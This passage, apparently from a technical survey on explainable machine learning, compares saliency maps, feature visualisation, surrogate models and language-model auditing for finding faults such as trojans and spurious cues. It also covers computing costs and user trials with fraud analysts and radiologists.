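When the X-rays contained the tag, maps from three common methods resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.67. But on the same X-rays, maps from a healthy network that ignored the tag scored 0.46 to 0.56. Someone looking at a single map could easily mistake a healthy network for one that relied on the tag. No method reliably revealed the blur.

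The researchers then used X-rays without the tag, as a tester might if they didn't suspect it. They conclude that the methods could not reveal the fault. The scores are less clear, because the three methods' maps from the faulty and healthy networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper's rule of thumb counts as weak. The maps had changed, but a tester would need a healthy network for comparison to know that, and the maps could not mark the tag because these X-rays didn't contain it.

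Researchers asked 200 people how willing they were to recommend a faulty dog-breed classifier, and told only some of them about possible cues. Without an explanation, the median rating was 4 out of 5. With saliency maps it was 3, whether or not participants knew about the cues. Participants clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, only when they knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive an output is to a concept the user names.

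A saliency map can sometimes give a clue that a network relies on a particular cue, even when the image doesn't contain it. In a test from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network had learned to rely on a marker in one corner. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner on every image with the marker and on 92% of images without it. For the plain gradient, the figures were 96% with the marker and 56% without it. A developer who sees maps repeatedly highlight an empty corner has reason to be suspicious.

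But the marker always appeared in the same place, which probably made it easier to find. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network mistook a sheep for a cow because of a red patch in its training images. Grad-CAM could not show this cause because the photograph of the sheep had no patch. Tracing the mistake to the most influential training images revealed the cause.

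### Attribution and visualisation on the same networks

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested four attribution methods and caricatures on the same networks. Caricatures are a form of feature visualisation that synthesises a picture of what one layer detects in a given photograph. A program compared each suspect network's pictures for 50 ordinary photographs with those of 12 healthy networks, and flagged the suspect if its pictures were more unusual than those of any healthy network.

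Ten of the 24 suspect networks had been trained in very different ways, and most of these had noticeably lower accuracy. Every method flagged nearly all of the ten, but an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed most of them too. The other 14 were harder:

| Method | Trojan (6 networks) | Spurious cue (4) | Class missing from training (3) | Trained on blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
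| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures were best at flagging trojans and integrated gradients at flagging spurious cues, although with so few networks the order could easily change. All four attribution methods were almost perfect at picking out the images that set off a trojan, while caricatures of most layers did little better than chance. Integrated gradients could therefore identify a triggered image in networks that they had failed to flag from ordinary photographs.

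These results come closest to a direct comparison of attribution and visualisation, but they depend on a program that had 12 healthy networks for reference. They don't show that a person would notice the difference or could work out the cause.

### Auditing clinical models by queries

A tester can look for faults in a model that uses tabular data by changing the inputs and recording the predictions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the large language model GPT-6 Astra tested 32 models this way. Each model used 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict either death within six months of the stroke or a combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. Eight of the models were clean, and the other 24 were copies with one planted fault each.

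A fault could be a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age. Liu and Yang measured the faults in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an outcome happens to the chance that it doesn't. For the underestimated groups, the model's log-odds were too low by 1, so it would estimate a 50% risk as 27%.

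Astra audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions. Each time, it had to write a surrogate and list the model's problems, which a program then judged by rules fixed in advance. Liu and Yang compared Astra's surrogates with ones an analyst fitted, and its fault-finding with that of a script written to find faults.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's fidelity (mean R²) | 0.976 | 0.959 (analyst) |
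| Terms in the surrogate | 128 (median) | 42 (analyst) |
| Planted faults found | 69 of 72 runs | 24 of 24 models (script) |
| Reported problems that failed the check | 655 of 1,089 | 0 of 45 (script) |

Astra's surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's but three times as long. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not read one at a glance. A program can use such a surrogate to test claims about the model, but it isn't a readable student model in practice. Access to the weights made little difference to fidelity, which for two clean neural networks was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

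Astra either found the planted fault in all three runs on a model or missed it in all three, so the 72 runs amount to only 24 independent tests, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. Astra missed only the smallest reversal, which concerned a disorder of spatial perception. It listed the planted fault first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

The script had advantages that make its perfect record less impressive. Its programmers knew which three kinds of fault to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors. It also measured faults in much the same way as the check did, so its reports were almost certain to pass. Astra had no list of risk factors, but its instructions named the three kinds of fault. The study therefore doesn't show whether Astra would find a kind of fault that nobody had described to it.

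Sixty per cent of Astra's checkable reports failed the check, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. To pass, most reports had to describe an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% risk to 56%. Of the 655 failures, 412 described real effects, nearly all of them steps, that were too small to pass. Another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of checkable reports, described effects that could not be found in the model. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure.

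A hospital would also struggle to tell a clean model from a faulty one by the number of problems listed. Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems per run for clean models and 10.0 for faulty ones. Most were steps in tree-based models, whose predictions always move in steps. The first problem listed is not reliable either. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the first one was not in the model.

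Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that raised the risk more together than separately. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A faithful account of a model includes the noise the model has learned, so doctors should not treat such a list as medical findings.

Astra's 96% is not comparable with the 49% in Casper and colleagues' survey, because the 96% comes from a language model that could query tables freely, and the 49% comes from people choosing among eight options after looking at ten pictures per fault.

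### Choosing a method for a fault

Plain error analysis means grouping a model's mistakes and looking for a pattern. It needs cases with known outcomes but no explanation method. The table compares it with the methods best supported by evidence for each kind of fault. The entries on error analysis are mostly inferences from the nature of the fault, since few of these studies tested error analysis directly.

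| Fault | Method with the best support | Would error analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A visible cue that someone suspects | Saliency maps of images with the cue, followed by a test without it | Yes, by comparing accuracy with and without the cue |
| A patch or object missing from the available images | Synthesised pictures, followed by a test of each guess | No |
| A style or blur across the whole image | None is reliable | Only if someone thinks of testing altered images |
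| Wrong labels in the training data | Not saliency maps | Partly, by rechecking the labels of images the model gets wrong |
| A class missing from the training data | None of the five tested by Denain and Steinhardt | Yes, from the accuracy for each class |
| A reversed effect, misjudged group or sudden step in a table | Queries by a script or language model, with each report checked | Yes, if enough affected patients have known outcomes |

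Error analysis does better when the fault causes mistakes in a group that somebody can name. The clearest example is the networks with a missing class. All five visualisation methods missed this fault, but the networks' accuracy on the missing class was zero. The textbook's marker is another example, because accuracy fell from 98% to 63% without it. Unlike a saliency map, that comparison measures how much the network depends on the marker.

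The main weakness of relying on test accuracy is that the test data may contain the same cue as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that accuracy then stays high and hides the fault. If every X-ray from one hospital carries that hospital's tag, a network that relies on the tag will pass the test, and the fault will appear only when the network is used elsewhere.

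Software can group the mistakes automatically, but people still have to interpret the groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different users formed different hypotheses about the same group of images. Even when a description fitted most of the group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that such groups show which cases are at risk, but not which cue the model uses or where that cue is in the image.

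Saliency maps can help with that second step, especially if the developer looks at many of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines maps into a table that scores recognisable parts of the images. This can reveal a cue that is rare or changes position, which a few separate maps might miss. Having experts read the maps also helps. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how radiologists used saliency maps to judge whether a network was relying on arrows, side markers or the borders of lung images. The radiologists did not need to know the cue beforehand, because they knew which parts of an image should not affect a diagnosis.

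Neither main study included decision trees. If a small tree makes the decisions, a doctor may be able to spot a reversed effect by reading it, as researchers did with asthma in the pneumonia model. If the tree is only a surrogate, the doctor would still have to check any suspicious branch against the black-box model.

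## Working out the computing cost

The four methods need computation at different times. A decision tree needs it once, when an algorithm grows the tree, which took up to about 1,000 seconds in the bicycle-rental experiment. Reading a path off the tree afterwards takes almost no computation. Model distillation also needs it once, to produce the teacher's outputs and fit the student. Saliency maps need new computation for each decision to be explained, and feature visualisation needs it for each unit to be inspected.

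For neural networks, practitioners can estimate how much computation a method needs by counting forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass works from the output back to the input to compute derivatives. The counts don't depend on the hardware, so practitioners can use them to compare methods before running any.

### Counting passes

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
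|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or Grad-CAM, per decision | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, per decision | 30–50 | 30–50 |
| Integrated gradients, per decision | 30–300 | 30–300 |
| RISE, per decision | 500 | 0 |
| LIME, per decision | 1,000 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP, per decision | 1,000–2,208 | 0 |
| Feature visualisation, per unit | 100–2,560 | 100–2,560 |
| Readable student, once | 1 per training input | 0 |

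RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the score high. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature combinations. Calculating them exactly for a model with 25 features would take 2²⁵ forward passes, or about 34 million.

The ranges are wide because users choose the settings. For integrated gradients, *MambaLIFT* (2026) used 30 steps, *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) 80, *Playing the network backward* (2026) 100, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) 300. Feature visualisation varies even more. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used 100 steps, *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) 400, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) 2,000, compared with 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*. The software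 can also stop once the activation reaches a chosen threshold, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes, so some units take more computation than others.

If the black box is a collection of trees, such as XGBoost, an algorithm called TreeSHAP can compute attributions from the trees' structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its running time as proportional to T · L · D², for T trees with L leaves and depth D. With 100 trees, 64 leaves and depth six, that is about 230,000 simple steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

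### A thousand units or ten thousand images

Visualising 1,000 units with 512 optimisation steps each takes 512,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps per image would use the same number of pairs to explain 10,240 images.

One optimisation run per unit may not be enough, because different random starting images can lead to different pictures. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) ran the procedure five times for each target and used the run with the highest activation as the main result. Five runs for each of the 1,000 units would take 2.56 million pairs, as many as running integrated gradients on 51,200 images.

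A modern graphics processor (GPU) can do this many computations quickly. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports 1.586 milliseconds per step of integrated gradients on ResNet-101, a convolutional network, using an A100 GPU and batches of 64. At that rate, 512,000 pairs take about 14 minutes.

The estimate is probably optimistic for feature visualisation. The steps of integrated gradients are independent, so a GPU can process many at once. In feature visualisation, each step changes the picture left by the previous one, so the steps for one unit have to run in sequence, though the software can process several units at once. If it processes one unit at a time, *Extremal Contours* (2025), a saliency method that also optimises step by step, is a better guide. It took about 8 seconds for roughly 1,000 steps on an RTX 3090, an older GPU. At that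 speed, 1,000 units would take a little over an hour.

With large networks, computation can limit the number of runs. The TRIBE v2 experiment used a model that predicts brain activity, and a single forward pass through the model's largest component saturated an RTX 3090. The researchers called computation their main bottleneck and said it was why they stopped at five runs per target.

### When a student becomes cheaper

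A surrogate costs more than a single attribution but can be used for any number of decisions. The number of explained decisions at which the two costs are equal is

N = (m · q + f) / (e − r)

Here m is the number of inputs on which the practitioner runs the teacher. The other variables are amounts of compute: q for one run of the teacher, f for fitting the student, e for explaining one decision by attribution, and r for checking the surrogate's reasons for one decision against the teacher.

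Suppose m is 50,000, including the inputs kept for measuring fidelity, and f is negligible, as it would be for a small greedy tree. Let one forward pass be the unit of computing time. On the smaller of two image networks in *MambaLIFT*, a forward pass took 0.012 seconds and a gradient 0.027 seconds, so a forward-backward pair takes about 2.25 units. The ratio will differ somewhat for other networks.

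| Attribution method | Cost per decision | Break-even without checks | Break-even with five checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.25 | 22,222 decisions | Never |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 112.5 | 444 | 465 |
| RISE, 500 queries | 500 | 100 | 101 |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP, 1,000 queries | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

A student therefore takes less total computation than a masking method after very few decisions. It may never take less than a plain gradient, because checking the student's reasons with five queries already takes more computation than the gradient does.

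N counts only the decisions that someone explains. A lender that owes reasons only to refused applicants, and refuses a tenth of all applicants, would need about 500 applications to reach the break-even point of 50. If the lender replaces its model every month, it has to train a new student and reach the break-even point again each time. But a lender that has already recorded its model's outputs on past applications can train the student on those, which removes most of the initial computation.

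The calculation compares prices only, not fidelity.

### From passes to seconds

Chen and colleagues reported pass counts along with times measured on an RTX 4090 GPU. The table shows seconds per image for three networks. CLIP and LanguageBind are networks trained to match images with text.

| Method | Forward / backward passes | CLIP, ResNet-101 | CLIP, ViT-L | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
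| Plain gradient | 1 / 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 80 / 80 | 0.59 | 1.50 | 29.1 |
| RISE | 500 / 0 | 0.74 | 2.04 | 67.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,000 / 0 | 2.45 | 4.34 | 138.6 |

On the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, integrated gradients took seven times as long as a plain gradient, although it used 80 times as many passes. A single small pass has a fixed overhead and leaves much of the GPU idle, while a large batch uses the hardware better. On LanguageBind, integrated gradients took 72 times as long, close to the ratio of passes. Pass counts are a better guide to time for large networks, where time matters most.

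*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. On average, Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds, the plain gradient 32, integrated gradients 480 and LIME 1,488, while occlusion took 11 seconds. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds, less than the plain gradient, even though it averages several gradients. Differences of a few milliseconds in this benchmark therefore probably reflect the software more than the methods.

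More computation does not guarantee a more faithful saliency map. In Chen and colleagues' deletion test on the ViT-L version of CLIP, where a lower score is better, Kernel SHAP used the most passes but scored 0.281, compared with 0.162 for RISE and 0.160 for integrated gradients.

### Memory, checks and staff time

Pass counts don't measure memory use. To compute derivatives, software has to keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. On the smaller network in *MambaLIFT*, a forward pass needed 0.02 gigabytes, a gradient needed 0.15, and integrated gradients with 30 steps needed 1.18. If memory grew in proportion to the number of steps, running 300 at once would need about 12 gigabytes, more than the 8 available on the GPU used for the measurements. Splitting the steps into smaller batches solves this but takes longer. Masking methods don't have to store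 these activations because they need no backward pass.

Checking a method also adds computation. Repeating the 17-stage randomisation test on 100 images, using integrated gradients with 50 steps, takes 85,000 extra forward-backward pairs, enough for 1,700 ordinary explanations. At the A100 rate, this takes only about two minutes.

Staff time is likely to cost more than computing. If a developer spends two minutes comparing each visualisation with photographs that activate the same unit, 1,000 units take 33 hours, while the computing takes about an hour at most for a network of moderate size. Reducing the number of steps from 512 to 256 would save at most half an hour of computing and might make the pictures harder to interpret. Inspecting fewer units would save far more time. Trials with the intended readers add to staff time, whichever method produced the explanation.

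### Paying for queries to a language model

When a provider charges for each query, computation can become the largest cost. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used language models to make decisions from financial tables and explained those decisions with SHAP. Explaining one loan decision based on 21 features took about 440 model calls, even with a version of SHAP chosen because it needs a fifth as many calls as the alternative.

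At an assumed price of one cent per call, each explanation would cost $4.40, or $44,000 for 10,000 applicants. Querying the model on 50,000 applications to train and test a surrogate would cost $500. With five checks per decision, the surrogate would become cheaper after about 115 decisions. If fitting the surrogate costs little, the price per call does not affect this break-even point, because it is the same for both options.

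Long documents cost more to explain because providers usually charge by the amount of text. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of GPT-4o's answers to yes-or-no questions about legal contracts. For their example contract of 6,000 words, LIME's 1,000 altered copies would contain up to 6 million words to explain one answer. There would still be only one copy for every six words whose influence LIME has to estimate. In their test, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest did not change GPT-4o's answer.

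To fix this, they used a cheaper language model to find the relevant passages, then queried GPT-4o on versions of the document in which only those passages varied. Deleting the top-ranked words now lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.48 on average. Using the cheaper model for the whole explanation failed on these contracts, even with 10,000 altered copies.

That approach has worked better elsewhere. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) reports savings of up to 88% from explaining a cheaper model instead of GPT-4o, after checking whether the cheaper model was a suitable substitute. As with any surrogate, the cheaper model's explanation may not hold for the original model.

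Someone who runs an open-weight language model spends time instead of money. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed explanations of film-review classifications by Llama-3.1-8B. The plain gradient took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients took 6.45. Two methods that repeatedly alter the text and rerun the model took 17.5 and 45.2 seconds.

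### When a latency limit decides

Latency is the delay before the explanation appears. Dhar and colleagues point out that lightweight methods may be the only option in systems that have to respond quickly, such as those that classify mobile network traffic or detect anomalies.

Suppose a factory inspector needs to see the explanation within 100 milliseconds of the model's decision. Based on Nishankar and colleagues' averages, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM would meet this limit, but integrated gradients, RISE, LIME and occlusion would not. Tracing the path through a small decision tree would easily meet it, because that takes only a handful of comparisons.

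The practitioner could try to meet the limit by using about a fifth as many steps in integrated gradients, provided the resulting map still passes the completeness check.

Another option is to reuse earlier explanations. Singh and Roy (2026) tested this in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* with small devices in factories, vehicles and health monitoring. Generating an explanation took an average of 127 milliseconds on the device and 68 on a nearby server. Their system searched for a similar earlier input with the same prediction and, if it found one, returned that input's explanation. It found a match for 72% of requests, which reduced the average delay to 42 milliseconds.

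The reused explanations were slightly less faithful on average. The system scored 0.923, compared with 0.941 for explanations generated on the device. Some individual errors may be larger, because nearly identical images can have noticeably different saliency maps, and a reused map may highlight something that did not affect the new decision. Saving 85 milliseconds would not justify that risk if the inspector uses the map to decide whether to override the model.

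Many explanations aren't needed immediately. A hospital auditing last month's scans can compute the saliency maps overnight. Even Kernel SHAP, which takes 4.34 seconds per image on the larger version of CLIP, would produce 1,000 maps in about 72 minutes, so the hospital could choose a method for its fidelity rather than its speed.

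## Testing explanations with the people who will use them

An explanation can be faithful to the model and easy to compute but useless to its readers. Researchers test usefulness by asking readers which explanation they prefer, asking them to predict the model's output, or measuring whether they make better decisions. These tests often give different results. A loan officer might like an explanation and use it to predict which applications the model will refuse, but still approve the same bad loans.

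### Preference, prediction and decisions

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar et al., 2020) surveyed which explanations people prefer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared explanations of neural networks for images, text, audio and sensor readings. They preferred explanations that used examples, except when a network judged the sentiment of a text. In that case they preferred LIME, which highlights words.

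Such a survey can help a practitioner choose a format people are willing to read, but it can't show whether they understand the model any better. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) cite research in which explanations led people to trust biased models.

Fluent text makes ratings especially hard to interpret. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn saliency maps and the images that activate a network's channels into plain descriptions. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, the French fries activated an important channel that usually responded to parallel wooden sticks. According to the generated text, the network had recognised French fries, which often come with cheeseburgers, but it may only have detected stick shapes. The researchers asked 21 volunteers to rate the quality and helpfulness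 of texts for eight images. High ratings would not show that the volunteers could spot a plausible but wrong explanation.

Prediction tests are more objective because people's answers can be checked against the model's output. But people seldom have to predict a model's output at work, where they can usually see it. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted the model's output did not indicate whether the explanations helped them with a real task.

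In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured both prediction and decisions in experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a linear regression model, which adds up weighted features. The model used either all eight features that participants could see or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's output. The rounded predictions were identical in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

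For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than others did, even though the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own. People who saw the weights, whether two or eight, were less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two odd apartments. A later, unplanned analysis found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

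The likely cause is that the weights distracted people from the apartments. In another experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights also corrected more mistakes when they had to estimate the price before seeing the model. A lender could use both remedies by asking loan officers for their own view first and flagging unusual applications.

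These experiments don't show that hiding a model's workings makes its users safer, because the mistakes were visible from the apartments themselves. A mistake in a model's rule, such as the pneumonia model assigning lower risk to patients with asthma, may be visible only to someone who can inspect the rule.

### Designing a trial

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, the practitioner needs the people who do the job, a task they would do at work and real cases. Past cases with known outcomes are safest, because mistakes harm nobody and the practitioner can mark every decision immediately. The trial should compare four conditions, or arms:

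| What people see | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Nothing | How well people decide by themselves |
| Data and the model's output | Data only | Whether the model helps |
| Data, output and explanation | Data and output | Whether the explanation adds anything |
| Data, output and a sham explanation | The real explanation | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

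A test in which nobody uses the model without explanations can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, described by Amarasinghe and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. Their decisions improved when they had both a model and SHAP explanations of its output. But no anaesthetist used the model without explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the model.

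A sham explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information about the model. User tests need one for comparison because any explanation might make people slow down and think harder. The output of an edge detector would be a strict comparison for a saliency map because the two can look so alike.

The measure of success should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Counting correct decisions gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary second scan. The practitioner should choose the weights before seeing the results and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable weights. The time people take also matters if they have many cases to review.

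The number of cases depends on the difference the practitioner wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in two arms, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold when each arm has

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose radiologists using a model miss 15% of tumours, and a hospital hopes that saliency maps will reduce this to 10%. A trial comparing radiologists with and without the maps needs about 680 scans with a tumour in each arm, or about 3,400 scans per arm if one scan in five has a tumour. This calculation treats the radiologists' decisions as independent, so a trial with only a few radiologists may need more scans.

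If every participant starts with data only and finishes with explanations, practice or tiredness can look like an effect of the explanations. The order of the arms should therefore vary between participants, and no participant should judge the same case twice within a short time.

### Two studies of fraud analysts

Two studies followed much of this design with the same three professional analysts, who review online purchases for an e-commerce company. A random forest gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review most of the rest. In both studies, each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. These explanations were attributions for tabular data, so the results don't apply directly to saliency maps of images.

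In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts transaction data alone, then data with the model's score, then data with the score and an explanation. They tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. Half of the purchases in the study were fraudulent.

| What analysts saw | Cases | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Seconds per case |
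|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Analysts were most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and explanations seemed to recover between half and four fifths of that loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. For SHAP, a rough 95% interval for the gain over the score alone runs from about 0 to 18 points, so the explanations may have helped a lot or not at all.

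Of the three methods, the analysts gave TreeInterpreter the most positive answers, although they were least accurate when using it. LIME was their least favourite, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. One feature appeared in 90% of them, compared with 45% for TreeInterpreter's most common feature.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' work. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, used 500 cases in each arm and let analysts pass suspicious purchases to a senior colleague. They also added two sham explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the number of cents in the price.

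They measured success by the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. After examining the data and consulting the analysts, they assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase of value v costs 3v. Declining a legitimate purchase has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth 3v. The expected cost is therefore 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v = 0.8v. A legitimate purchase can bring in 4v, counting the future ones, so

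revenue lost = (3F + 0.8B) / 4L

Here F is the total value of frauds that analysts approved, B is the value of legitimate purchases they declined, and L is the value of all legitimate purchases.

A more accurate analyst can do worse on this measure. For example, if 15 of 100 purchases of $100 each are fraudulent, an analyst who approves 8 frauds and declines 10 legitimate purchases is 82% accurate and loses 9.4% of the revenue. Another who approves 6 frauds and declines 16 legitimate purchases is 78% accurate but loses 9.1%. Approving everything would be 85% accurate and lose 13.2%.

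| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
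| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

None of the differences in lost revenue was statistically significant under any set of costs the researchers tried. The score saved analysts 28 seconds per case. Referrals to a senior colleague fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of cases, and because the researchers added ten minutes for each referral, this drop accounts for about 22 of those seconds. Adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations to the score made analysts significantly slower, by about 15 seconds per case.

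The explanations made analysts more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy but also the greatest loss of revenue. Analysts rated LIME's information most highly, although it had been their least favourite method in the earlier study. They rated the sham explanations much lower, so they could tell something was wrong, but they performed about as well with these as with the real ones.

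The study gives no evidence that these explanations added value, but it was too small to rule out a benefit or a serious harm. At a 15% fraud rate, each arm had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49.3% of them with the score and 38.7% with LIME. A 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 points better with LIME to 26 points worse. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size would need about 340 frauds, or nearly 2,300 purchases, in each arm.

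It may also have been hard for explanations to help with the uncertain cases. An attribution can show why a purchase scored 560, but it can't supply evidence that the model lacks. In interviews, the analysts asked for other things, such as the past accuracy of similar explanations and a single screen with the important information. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another read and checked each one.

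### Which design changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study can't show how much each change mattered. The table below gives a partial answer by recalculating the earlier results as if only 15% of purchases had been fraudulent. It assumes that analysts would still have caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate purchases, uses Amarasinghe and colleagues' costs, and treats every purchase as having the same value.

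| What analysts saw in the earlier study | Reported accuracy | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Revenue lost at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

Changing the fraud rate alone reverses one of the main findings. At a rate of 15%, analysts would have been more accurate with any of the explanations than with the data alone, because they declined fewer legitimate purchases and most purchases would have been legitimate. Including the costs as well removes most of that advantage. SHAP and LIME then perform about as well as the data alone, and TreeInterpreter performs slightly worse.

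Neither change explains why the score reduced accuracy in the earlier study and raised it in the later one. The analysts may have approved too many purchases because they expected a fraud rate close to the one they saw at work, when in fact half the purchases were fraudulent. That might explain low accuracy in every arm, but not why the score made it worse. The difference may also be due to chance, since the two arms had only 200 cases each. By the later study, the analysts had also gained experience with the scores.

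Both studies ran the arms in the same fixed order, so practice may have contributed to the differences, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect. The analysts saw SHAP before any other explanations and the sham explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

The two studies' findings on explanations differ less than their conclusions suggest, since neither found a statistically significant improvement in accuracy over the score alone. A company considering such explanations would need a larger trial that varied the order of the arms before assuming that the extra reading time was worthwhile.

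### Saliency maps with lay users and clinicians

Saliency maps have helped lay people in at least one experiment, in which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that the maps made participants less willing to recommend a faulty dog-breed classifier. The typical participant still ended up undecided rather than opposed, so the maps would be only a small improvement for a company that relied on such testers.

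Clinicians have reacted less favourably. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise a group of muscle diseases in magnetic resonance images, and it classified about 95% of the images correctly. Seven radiologists then judged its saliency maps for five images that a senior radiologist had already marked.

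Some of the radiologists called individual maps "meaningful" or "fairly useful", but most saw limited diagnostic value. They complained that the maps highlighted areas outside the muscle, missed parts of the disease or were too broad. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

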